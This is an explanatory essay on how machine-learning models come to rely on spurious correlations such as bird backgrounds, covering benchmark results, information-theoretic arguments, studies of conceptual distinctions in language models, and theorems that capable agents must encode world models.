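# Real structure and spurious correlation: whether learning systems can be made to tell them apart

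## What it means for a model to tell structure from coincidence

A machine-learning model is a program that engineers fit to examples so that it can make predictions about new cases, such as which kind of bird a photograph shows or which word comes next in a text. The model can come to depend on any regularity in the examples that improves its predictions. Some of these regularities reflect how the world works, and others are accidents of which examples people gathered. A model that depends on an accident can score well for a long time and then fail when it is first used in a different place. Machine learning has given practical importance to an old problem in statistics and philosophy, which is whether learning systems can tell the two kinds of regularity apart and what that would mean for a system that only predicts.

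The usual illustration is a classifier that recognises birds by their backgrounds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto scenes from another collection. The task is to label each picture "waterbird" or "landbird". In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. In the test pictures, as *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes them, each kind of bird appears equally often over both. Sagawa and colleagues trained a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, called weights) until it labelled all 4,795 training pictures correctly. On new pictures, its average accuracy was 97.3% when the four combinations of bird and background were weighted by their shares of the training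 set, but its accuracy on the worst combination was 60.0%, where coin tossing would give 50%. A network that used only the background would score near zero on the mismatched pictures, so this one was also using the bird, but too little to label those pictures reliably.

The effect persists. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained a standard classifier on the same data and measured 93.6% accuracy over the whole test set and 74.9% on the worst combination of bird and background. When they left out the 240 training pictures in which bird and background do not match, accuracy fell to 68.4% overall and 33.4% on the worst combination.

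In this example the bird is the core feature, the property of the input that should determine the label. The link between bird type and background is a spurious correlation, an association that holds in the training data but can fail elsewhere because it comes from coincidence, selection or a common cause. It becomes a shortcut once a trained model uses it to make predictions. Backgrounds match the bird in nearly all the training pictures but in half the test pictures. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst.

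An environment is a source of data in which some associations differ from those in other sources. For example, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) collected animal pictures from twenty fixed wildlife cameras for *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. Each camera's background hardly changes from one picture to the next, so each location is its own environment. Recognition systems trained at some locations did poorly at new ones.

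### Why training on average error can favour the background

Engineers usually train a classifier by empirical risk minimisation. They choose a loss ℓ, a number that grows as a prediction gets worse, and then search for the model f that makes the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

(1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here each x is a picture and each y is its correct label. The formula has no term for where a regularity came from or whether it will last. It also weights every picture equally, so rare combinations have little effect on the result. Roder and Schweighofer list 184 landbirds over water and 56 waterbirds over land in the training set, so a rule that used only the background would get all 240 wrong and still be right on 95% of the training pictures.

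The background can predict the label better than the bird's shape does. Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common. The visible shape of the bird, the core feature, indicates the correct label in only 90% of pictures, because some are blurred or odd, while the background indicates it in 95%. Given the label, the two err independently. If the shape indicates a waterbird and the background a landbird, then either the bird is a waterbird and the background is misleading (0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045), or it is a landbird and the shape is misleading (0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095). The odds are therefore 19 to 9 that the bird is a landbird, as the background indicates.

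| Shape indicates | Background indicates | Odds, waterbird to landbird |
|---|---|---|
| waterbird | waterbird | 171 to 1 |
| waterbird | landbird | 9 to 19 |
| landbird | waterbird | 19 to 9 |
| landbird | landbird | 1 to 171 |

The best possible predictor therefore follows the background in every row and scores 95%. The shape affects only how confident it should be, which is about 99% when shape and background agree and 68% when they conflict. Now suppose the background matches the label in only 10% of cases, as it might if somebody photographed mostly ducks on lawns and pigeons in harbours. The same rule scores 10%, while a rule that used only the shape would still score 90%. The shape rule does better whenever the background's match rate is below 90%.

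Trained networks behave much as the arithmetic predicts. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) coloured images of handwritten digits red or green. The digit's shape agreed with the label 75% of the time. Its colour agreed 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in another, but only 10% in the test environment. A network trained to minimise average error scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test, while a network given the same digits in grey scored 73.0% in the test. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced this set-up to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, which makes it the same calculation as the bird example with different numbers. The best predictor on the training environments followed the colour and was wrong 90% of the time once the correlation between colour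 and label was reversed.

This explains shortcuts only where the core feature predicts the label less reliably than the spurious one. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) describes this case when it explains why training on average error leads a model to rely on the spurious feature. In Waterbirds, however, the species fully determines the label, and 240 training pictures contradict the background rule. The network of Sagawa and colleagues fitted all 240 and still failed on new pictures of the same kind. A likely reason, given in the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), is that a large network can memorise the exceptions one by one and keep using the background rule for everything else.

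The training data alone don't determine which rule a network learns. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners and smaller. A network could therefore classify the images perfectly by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by position, and testing it on more images of the same kind would not show which rule it had learned. When the researchers moved the objects around, a simple fully connected network dropped to random guessing, so it had learned position. They note that a convolutional network could not have learned the position rule, because it applies the same small filters all over an image. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of pattern it tends to extrapolate when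 the data leave several possibilities open.

### Where spurious correlations come from

Chance is the simplest source of spurious correlation. Suppose you have ten pictures and a thousand irrelevant yes-or-no features, each as random as a coin toss. Each feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the labels on all ten pictures, so on average about one will. With twenty pictures, the expected number falls to about a thousandth. More examples solve the problem if the number of candidate features stays fixed, but big datasets tend to gain features as well as examples. Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, proved that any large enough database must contain correlations of any specified type, even if the data are randomly generated. They conclude that most correlations are spurious. This conclusion is about all the patterns in a huge table and doesn't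 establish how likely a particular one is to be accidental. The usual way to find out is to test that correlation on a fresh sample.

Other spurious correlations are stable and come from a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2012) sets out the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's classic account of them. Suppose two events A and B occur together more often than they would if they were independent, p(A and B) > p(A)p(B), and neither causes the other. Then they have a common cause C, and conditioning on C removes the correlation: p(A and B | C) = p(A | C)p(B | C). For wild birds, the common cause is the animal's own make-up. A duck's webbed feet and oily feathers put it on the water and also make it a waterbird, but the lake behind it plays no part in making it one.

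The third source is biased collection, in which the way people gather or combine data creates a link. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that worked on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token that staff place in the frame. The token has no bearing on a patient's lungs, but it became predictive when scans were pooled from hospitals with different rates of pneumonia. Strictly speaking, Waterbirds also belongs here, because Sagawa and colleagues chose the 95% match when they pasted the pictures together, in imitation of a link that exists in nature.

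*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that only the sampling introduced. If a photographer's signature happens to appear on all the waterbird pictures and none of the others, the correlation comes from the sampling, and a larger random sample of bird pictures would remove it. The link between waterbirds and water is harder to deal with because waterbirds really do spend more time on water. Careful sampling won't remove that correlation, and a classifier that uses it will often be right in ordinary use. It is spurious only because the task is to classify the bird. If the task were to name the habitat, the background would be the core feature, which is why some writers hold that a correlation can be called spurious only relative to a purpose.

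Definitions in the literature differ for the same reason, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified one. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, start from correlation without causation. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious if we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, define a spurious feature as one that adds information about the target beyond the core feature during training but adds none in deployment. The bird calculation shows that the choice of definition matters. A background that matches the label 10% of the time in deployment is as informative as one that matches 90% of the time, since a model could simply predict the opposite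 label. It would therefore not count as spurious under the information definition, even though a model trained on the old pattern fails badly.

### What a network can be committed to

Philosophers call the things a theory takes to be real its ontological commitments. The American philosopher W. V. Quine proposed the best-known test for them in 1948, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Commitment* treats his version as the orthodox one. The test applies to a theory written in formal logic, with variables governed by phrases such as "there is an x such that". The theory is committed to whatever those variables must range over for its sentences to be true. For example, a theory containing "there is an x such that x is an electron" is committed to electrons. The test doesn't determine whether a theory is true, so a theory that says there are centaurs is committed to them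 even though none exist.

Ontological commitment applies to sets of sentences, and to people only through the theories they accept. A bird classifier contains no sentences, only weights and a procedure that turns pixels into a label. A language model does produce sentences, but they include fiction and both sides of most arguments, and it is hard to say which of them would make up the theory it accepts. For the term to be useful here, it has to mean a learner's tendency to treat some structure as real by relying on it in new cases and ignoring what lies outside it.

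How a network extrapolates is one kind of evidence about that disposition. Two networks can agree on every training picture and every test picture from the same source, yet disagree about a star placed in a corner where only moons appeared during training. By this test, the network that Geirhos and colleagues trained relied on position rather than shape.

The other kind comes from changing something irrelevant and seeing whether the model responds. This takes an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside instead of only observing it. For example, one can keep the bird in a photograph, swap the lake behind it for a forest, and see whether the label changes. (Roder and Schweighofer use such swaps to make training pictures, as a method of repair.) With photographs, people have to stipulate that the background is irrelevant, but Tanaka and colleagues found a case where irrelevance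 follows from the mathematics. Their model predicts which of two search algorithms will do better at finding the lowest point of a function. Both algorithms use only the order of the function's values, so stretching the values without reordering them changes neither the algorithms' behaviour nor the right prediction. After the stretching, the model's R², the usual measure of how much of the variation a prediction accounts for, fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A second model, restricted to features that stretching cannot affect, scored 0.45 both times, so an ordinary test without the stretching would have picked the first model.

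Commitment in this sense, unlike Quine's, comes in degrees and can depend on instructions. The Waterbirds network that scored 60.0% on its worst group relied partly on the bird and partly on the lake, whereas a theory either requires electrons or does not. Roder and Schweighofer gave the test pictures to Qwen3-VL, a model that handles both images and text, and told it to ignore the background. The model scored 86.5% overall and 70.6% on the worst group, and did significantly worse without the instruction. Encoding the background internally is not enough for commitment, because a network can carry information about lakes that has no influence on its labels. Quine drew a similar distinction between a theory's ontology and its "ideology", the stock of concepts it can express.

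People who accept all of this still disagree about what models learn from training. Some argue that a system built only to predict treats every correlation that lowers its error as potentially meaningful, because it has no grounds for discounting any of them. Others argue that a model cannot predict accurately over a wide enough range of cases without recovering the structure behind the data, so capable models must end up with a world model, an internal representation of the states of some domain and how they change. A third group accepts this only where the data come from varied environments or interventions and added assumptions secure identifiability, meaning that only one structure, up to harmless relabelling, fits unlimited data. A fourth holds that a correlation is spurious only relative to a purpose, so a model cannot separate real correlations from accidental ones until someone specifies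 what the model is for.

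## The view that prediction makes every correlation count

The argument that a predictor has no grounds for discounting any correlation starts from how engineers train language models. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training program computes a penalty of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The penalty is 1 bit if p was 50% and about 0.15 bits if p was 90%. The program then adjusts the model's weights to lower the average penalty, known as log loss or cross-entropy. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label the data, but training includes no explanation of why one token follows another.

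### What a correlation is worth in bits

Let Y be the next token (or the label of a picture), X the information a predictor already uses, and Z some further feature. The lowest average loss that any predictor can reach from X alone is the conditional entropy H(Y | X), which is the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. With Z as well, the lowest is H(Y | X, Z). For a predictor that already makes the best use of X, the most that Z can lower the expected loss is therefore

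H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, Z) = I(Y; Z | X)

This quantity is the conditional mutual information between Z and Y given X, which is the average of log₂ [p(y | x, z) / p(y | x)] over all cases. *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (Gadgil, Covert and Lee, 2023) proves the same result for a system that chooses which measurement to take next, such as a further medical test. With the best possible predictor, the average improvement in cross-entropy from one more feature equals that feature's conditional mutual information with the target.

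The formula contains only probabilities, so two features that have the same joint distribution with everything else have the same value, even if one is a duck's anatomy and the other is a photographer's habit. In the bird example, the shape indicates the right label in 90% of pictures and the background in 95%. The shape alone leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the label, and the two together leave 0.17. The background therefore adds about 0.30 bits of information to the shape, while the shape adds only 0.12 bits to the background.

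### Resnik's argument about nurses

In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, the linguist Philip Resnik (2025) applies this view to language models. He considers three statements that are statistically true in present-day America: nurses work in healthcare, they often wear blue on the job, and they tend to wear dresses to formal events. Working in healthcare is part of what "nurse" means. Wearing blue is a contingent fact that is harmless to use. Wearing dresses is also contingent, but in many settings it would be wrong to guess that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit, even if the statistics support the guess. In text, "nurse" appears near "hospital" because of its meaning and near "she" because of how society happens to be, but training registers both simply as co-occurrence. Resnik concludes that language models have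 "no basis for distinguishing" the three statements.

He would be shocked if systems this good at approximating human text had not captured much of the process that produces it. But that process includes stereotypes as well as grammar and everyday physics, and the model learns them together, with nothing to distinguish them. By this argument, a more capable model would also learn the stereotypes more accurately.

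Resnik also doesn't think later training solves the problem. Companies collect people's ratings of a model's outputs and adjust the model towards the outputs people prefer. The standard procedure also penalises the model for moving far from its original state, because it can otherwise drift into gibberish that happens to score well. Much of the original structure therefore survives by design. Resnik cites work by Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models describe African Americans favourably when asked directly but still show prejudice against their dialect. He therefore doesn't accept a model's answers to direct questions as evidence that it makes a distinction internally.

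He concedes that he has no proof that models lack the distinctions. He also limits the argument to general-purpose models trained only on a vast, unselected body of text, which excludes models also trained on images.

### Maps and pseudo-ontologies

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, made a different complaint in a 2023 newsletter post. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had read the approximate locations of cities from a model's internal activity, and took this as evidence that such models learn literal world models. Marcus accepted the result but replied that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". The recovered map put dozens of cities in the Atlantic. Researchers had also extracted rough geography from text by 2009 with much simpler methods, which work because people mention Dallas and Austin together in sentences about Texas.

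The most useful part of the post is a test that Marcus credits to Ernie Davis, his co-author on an earlier book. The tester picks a city that the model's internal map misplaces, asks the model how far that city is from a correctly placed one, and checks whether the answer reproduces the map's error. If it doesn't, the model is not using the map. Davis bet that it wouldn't, but the post reports no trial. The test distinguishes information that is merely present in the model from information that affects its output. The same doubt arises about a network that predicts planetary orbits accurately. Marcus's other evidence, such as illegal chess moves, came from the systems of 2023 and is weak evidence about current ones.

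*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) goes further, arguing that a model learns a "pseudo-ontology", a network of proximities between words, which the paper contrasts with relations between things. These proximities are between embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens inside a model. Training puts tokens with similar uses close together, so "Socrates", "Plato", "Athens" and "philosopher", which writers mention together, end up as neighbours. Following the proximities tends to give correct answers when there is plenty of text. At what the paper calls an ontological boundary condition, where text is sparse, the model produces a plausible continuation, such as a biography of a scholar who never existed, with no internal signal that it lacks the facts. The paper was a reply to a September 2025 OpenAI paper that blamed such fabrications on tests that penalise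 "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer.

The evidence comes from a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks each proposed answer against a structured database and blocks any it cannot validate. In tests on American rivers and on philosophers, it let no false answers through. This is weak support for a claim about the inside of the model, because a checker that holds the right answers will catch wrong ones whatever produced them. The argument from embeddings also has a gap, because co-occurrences carry some information about the world. People mention Socrates and Athens together because he lived there. How much of this information a model recovers has to be tested and can't be inferred from the origin of the embeddings.

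### When a correlation is worth nothing

In the derivation, a feature's value depends on what else the predictor knows, which weakens the conclusion considerably. In "The nurse said that … would be late", the word "nurse" helps to predict the pronoun. But in "My brother is a nurse, and yesterday … was late", the word "brother" already determines the pronoun, so the association between "nurse" and "she" adds nothing. If a model still gave "she" a 20% chance there, the mistake would add about 0.32 bits to its loss each time. Training on prediction therefore penalises the stereotype wherever the text contradicts it.

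The bird example shows the same effect, along with the effect of mixing sources:

| Pictures | Value of the background beyond the shape, in bits |
|---|---|
| Shape right in 90%, background in 95% | 0.30 |
| Shape right in 99%, background in 95% | 0.04 |
| Shape always right | 0 |
| Shape right in 90%; half the pictures from a source where the background matches in 95%, half from one where it matches in 10% | less than 0.001 |
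| The same mixture, but each picture reveals its source | 0.25 |

Mixing the two sources makes the background almost useless, because it matches the label in only 52.5% of the pooled pictures. But if a watermark or a camera's tint reveals the source, a predictor can follow the background in one source and reverse it in the other, so the background regains most of its predictive value. Varied data therefore make an unstable cue less useful only to the extent that the predictor cannot tell the sources apart.

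A predictor also has some basis for separating meanings from contingent facts, because writers treat them differently. They mention male nurses and nurses in green without much comment, but would need to explain a nurse who has never had anything to do with healthcare. To predict all these passages well, a model has to keep associating nurses with healthcare across contexts and stop associating them with dresses when the context rules that out. Resnik's other distinction, between harmless and objectionable contingent facts, is harder for a predictor to draw, because blue clothes and dresses could have identical statistics. A model could then learn the difference only from other passages in which people object to one of the inferences, and it would be learning what people object to.

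The derivation proves that the training objective never discounts a predictive feature because of its origin, but not that all features carry equal weight. The ideal bird predictor gives the background more weight than the shape, because the background alone shifts the odds by a factor of 19 and the shape alone by a factor of 9.

### Which distinctions do models make?

*The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models* (Köhler and Neuhaus, 2024) is an early study of the categories ChatGPT 3.5 uses. Asking for these categories directly produced summaries of the philosophical literature, so Köhler and Neuhaus asked for the difference between a monkey and a hammer, followed up on whatever categories the answer used, and kept those that recurred across conversations. The stable core divided entities into abstract and concrete, concrete entities into objects and occurrences, and natural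 objects into living and non-living. Outside this core, the answers contradicted each other. In reply to the same question, a shadow was a concrete entity in one conversation but not in another. A coin could be both concrete and abstract, which Köhler and Neuhaus call "ontological overload". They attribute the ontological commitments to the generated texts and think it is a category mistake to attribute an ontology to the model itself. The study gives no error rates, and the model is now several generations old.

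Later studies tested narrower distinctions quantitatively. Several of them use generics, which are statements about kinds, such as "lions have manes". People accept "lions have manes" but reject "lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes, so they don't judge by frequency alone. In *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, first presented in 2024, Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026) tested whether models separate properties that belong to a kind in principle from those that are merely common. On a scale from −3 to +3, people rated the truth of "airplanes have wings" at 2.9, and at 2.6 when the sentence began "because they are airplanes". For "airplanes have passengers", the same change lowered the rating from 1.8 to 0.6. In six older models, from BERT to GPT-2, the distinction largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for how common each property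 is. It was barely detectable in GPT-3.5 and clear in GPT-4. The results for older and newer models are not fully comparable, because the researchers measured distances between embeddings in the older models and put questions to the newer ones.

*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on twelve models. All twelve rated properties that belong to a kind in principle as more characteristic of it than other properties. Most of the larger models, like people, rejected "Canadians are right-handed", even though most Canadians are. The hardest contrast was between "ducks lay eggs", which is true of a minority of ducks, and "cars have radios", which is true of most cars. With frequency held constant, seven of the twelve models reliably rated laying eggs as more characteristic of ducks than having radios is of cars, and the two reasoning models showed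 the largest gaps.

Resnik would discount all of these ratings because they are answers to direct questions. But Abassy and colleagues also intervened inside six smaller models. They found the direction in which a model's internal state shifts as it rates a property more characteristic, then pushed the state that way while the model judged whether a generic was acceptable. All six models rated the generics more acceptable, and the increase was larger than after a random push of the same size. This is evidence that the distinction can affect what the model does. However, Abassy and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to generics about social groups, which include Resnik's example of nurses and dresses.

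Models' internal states also distinguish improbable events from impossible ones. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared sentences about chilling a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) and "yesterday" (nonsensical). They chose sentences so that the four types were about equally frequent in ordinary text and frequency would not reveal the type. In models with at least two billion weights, directions in their internal states derived from these sentences sorted new pairs from other datasets as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes far better. A model that had learned only how often things are said probably would not do this. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) is more cautious about a similar finding, reserving the word "concept" for structure that also carries over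 to new systems of rules and plays a causal part in judgement.

Together, these results are evidence against the claim that language models have no basis for distinguishing regularities of meaning from mere frequency. They don't show how consistently a model relies on that distinction when not asked about it.

### Simple features come first

A network can learn a shortcut even when a better feature is available. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an extreme case that Shah and colleagues built in 2020. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, with 0 always next to a car and 1 always next to a truck. Either half provides one bit of information about the label, which is all a model needs, and adds nothing once the model uses the other half. Mutual information therefore cannot determine which half a network will learn. All the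 networks, including larger ones and ensembles, used the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their predictions. However, the 2026 paper reports that networks can respond to the photograph, if one treats the top-ranked components of what they learn as their most important features.

This tendency to learn simple features over complex ones is called simplicity bias. According to the review of earlier experiments in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), it can persist even where the complex feature predicts better. Log loss helps to explain why. Each example pushes the classifier's output in proportion to the probability the classifier still assigns to the wrong label. This probability is about 50% at the start of training. Once the background rule gives the right label a probability of 95%, the push from a typical picture has fallen to a tenth of its original size,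 leaving little pressure to learn the bird's shape. The mismatched pictures still push hard, but there are few of them and a large network can memorise them.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that language models also learn simple statistics first, reproducing the frequencies of single tokens and short sequences before they learn more complex structure. A passage can often be predicted from a memorised phrase, a sentence template or its topic, and *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) argues that a low loss shows only that the model has found the easiest of these. Its remedy is to identify the harder passages with a short trial run of a small model, then show them to the main model more often. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) raises the possibility that networks favour the most frequent patterns rather than the simplest,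 and that frequent patterns in our data tend to be simple.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn the preference into a calculation. They model a learner as choosing the rule with the smallest total cost:

bits to describe the rule + N × average bits of error per example

where N is the number of training examples. Suppose that the bird's shape determines the label perfectly but takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the background does. A background that matches in 95% of pictures leaves 0.29 bits of error per picture, so the shape becomes the cheaper rule after about 3,500 pictures. If more varied photographs lower the match to 70%, the error rises to 0.88 bits and the switch comes after about 1,100.

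More data do not always help a network learn the robust rule. If the core feature is an imperfect guide, a network with enough examples can predict better by learning complicated cues to each picture's source and using the background accordingly, as in the last row of the table. The theory therefore predicts that networks will learn simple shortcuts from small datasets, the robust rule from medium-sized ones, and elaborate shortcuts from large ones. To test this, Marty and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with a misleading colour and a set of watermarks that identified the source. As the dataset grew, the networks moved through these solutions in the predicted order.

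The size of the window depends on how many bits a particular network needs to encode each rule, which the training objective does not specify. The derivation therefore cannot show whether "nurse" influences a large language model's choice of pronoun in a given context. Finding out requires replacing "nurse" with another occupation, keeping the rest of the sentence fixed, and measuring how much the probability of "she" changes.

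## The view that capable models must learn real structure

Replacing one word in a sentence tests a model in a single situation. According to the opposing view, a model that does well in enough different situations must have learned something about how the world works. A shortcut can get a model through any one situation, but every shortcut fails somewhere, so on this view shortcuts cannot explain success across enough different situations.

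For language models, some of the pressure to learn real structure comes from prediction itself. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example of the Golden Gate Bridge, which writers describe in many ways and in hundreds of languages. A model predicts better if it connects all these descriptions to one internal feature than if it learns separately what tends to follow each. Templeton and colleagues found such a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to mentions of it in different languages, and when the researchers amplified it, the model steered every conversation back to the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz also discuss grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and then, much later in training, switches abruptly to a simpler rule that works on new ones.

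These findings are evidence that training can reward a model for learning real structure, but they do not show whether the model could have become equally capable without learning it. A recent series of theorems addresses that question.

### What low regret requires

An early result of this kind is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that it shows only that some optimal controller is a fixed function of the system's state, and that this function could be trivial. The theorem therefore doesn't establish, as people usually assume, that any good controller of a system must contain a model of that system. Richens and Everitt proved a stronger result by considering how well an agent performs when its environment changes.

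An agent here is anything that makes decisions in order to score well on some measure, so a classifier counts as one. Its regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best possible policy:

δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy]

where U is the score, or utility, and E stands for its average. In the earlier bird example, the classifier that follows the background has no regret in training, but its regret rises to 0.8 (a score of 10% against a possible 90%) once the backgrounds mostly mismatch.

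Richens and Everitt consider an agent that keeps its regret at or below a small bound δ under a large set of interventions on its environment. An intervention might fix a variable at some value, shift it by a constant, or choose at random among such changes. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain. They prove that in almost all such problems the agent's decisions determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects the score, including variables the agent never observes. The causal model is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. For an optimal agent, the recovered model is exact. For small δ, the errors grow in proportion to δ, and the weakest causal links may be missing from the diagram. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to work out a low-regret policy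 for each change.

The proof recovers the model by mixing interventions. Suppose a doctor would treat a patient after one change to the ward but not after another. If the first change happens with probability q and the second otherwise, the doctor's decision switches at some value of q. At that value the two decisions have equal expected utility, which gives an equation for the probabilities involved, and enough such equations determine the whole model. Richens and Everitt explain why the result is plausible with the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where everyone has received a new treatment. The doctor can't experiment on the patients, so to keep judging their risks well, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

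In the bird example, a classifier could stay near the best possible score through every change to birds and backgrounds only if its behaviour encoded how the two are causally related. But the theorem does not guarantee that training will produce such a classifier. If two causal models fit the training data equally well, no training method can find the right one without further assumptions. In that case, no agent trained on those data can be robust in this sense.

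### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

The 2024 theorem covers only decisions that do not alter the environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that act on their surroundings, and it varies the agent's goals instead of its environment. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and each action leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of things to bring about in order, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth n is the length of the longest one. An agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. In this paper, a world model is an estimate of the transition probabilities.

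The proof shows how an observer can work out those probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Take a robot that has to push open a sticking door. Each push succeeds with probability p, which the observer doesn't know. The observer offers the robot a pair of goals. If its first action is a, it wins if at most r of the next ten pushes open the door. If its first action is b, it wins if more than r do. It then has to go back to the door and push it ten times whichever goal it has chosen, so its only real decision is the first one. For p = 0.3, the chances of winning are:

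| r | "At most r" wins | "More than r" wins | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | more than 1 |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | more than 2 |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | at most 3 |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | at most 4 |

As the observer raises r, an optimal robot switches from "more than" to "at most" when r reaches 3, the median number of successful pushes. This happens only if p is between about 0.26 and 0.36. With a hundred pushes, the switch would come at 30, which places p between about 0.296 and 0.306. The observer can repeat this for each combination of state, action and outcome to recover all the transition probabilities without looking inside the agent.

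A less capable robot may switch slightly too early or too late. With δ = 0.4 it could choose either goal at r = 2, because 38% is more than 0.6 × 62%, but in the other rows it has to choose the better one. Allowing for such mistakes, Richens and colleagues proved that the estimate P̂ of any transition probability P satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The bound on the agent's error shrinks as the agent succeeds more often and handles longer goals, roughly halving each time the depth quadruples. For P = 0.3 and a failure rate of 10%, the bound is 0.068 at depth 101 and 0.022 at depth 1,001. Even with a failure rate of 90%, it falls to about 0.02 at depth 10,001, so an agent that only occasionally achieves very long goals must still encode an accurate model. Rare events are an exception. For a transition with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the bound at depth 101 with a 10%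 failure rate is nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent need not have learned that the event can happen.

The theorem assumes that the failure rate holds for every goal, although the proof uses only n pairs of goals for each transition. To test what happens when this assumption fails, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the bound gave no guarantee. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error shrank with depth at the rate in the formula.

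### Weaker assumptions and remaining gaps

The original proof also requires an agent that always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended it to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below 1/2. Some such limit is unavoidable, because a robot that tossed a coin to choose between the two goals would always have a 50% chance of winning, which is at least half the best possible chance, and would need no information about the door. When δ is below 1/2, the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Cifuentes also extended the result to environments that the agent sees only in part, and reduced the number of goals the agent has to master.

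Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaced the worst case with an average, so that the agent's shortfall only has to be small on average over a set of test goals. The key step is that a small shortfall limits how often the agent can make the wrong choice. If one goal succeeds 80% of the time and the other 20%, an agent that picks the worse one in a tenth of cases loses 7.5% of its best possible score. To keep the average loss small, it has to choose correctly nearly always, except where the two goals are about equally likely to succeed. The average error in the recovered probabilities is then at most about

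t/√n + δ̄/c

where δ̄ is the average shortfall, and t and c are constants that depend on which close calls the proof sets aside.

When the agent sees only part of the state, its choices reveal less. A simple bet on an outcome shows whether the agent treats it as more likely than not, but the right bet is the same for a 60% chance as for a 90% chance. Nayebi recovers the probabilities themselves by having the agent choose between betting on the outcome and betting on lotteries with a range of known odds.

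In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider agents that have to work out from experience which of several environments they are in. If two environments require different actions in the same state, a near-optimal agent's memory must distinguish them there, but it need not if one action suits both. Recovering each environment's transition probabilities from the memory requires further assumptions about what the memory can predict.

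Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent need not learn the transition probabilities if it pursues only one-step goals in a fixed environment. It only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely. The best choice is the same whether two actions succeed 90% and 10% of the time or 30% and 20%. The 2024 theorem does cover single decisions such as classification, but only because it requires the agent to cope with many interventions.

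Success at long goals leaves a different gap, because an agent can achieve it without knowing which parts of a state cause which others. Suppose each state records the air pressure and a barometer reading. An agent can plan perfectly from the probabilities of how the pair changes over time, and these are almost always compatible with either one causing the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than coping with new goals. This gap matters for shortcuts because a bird and the lake behind it are also parts of one state.

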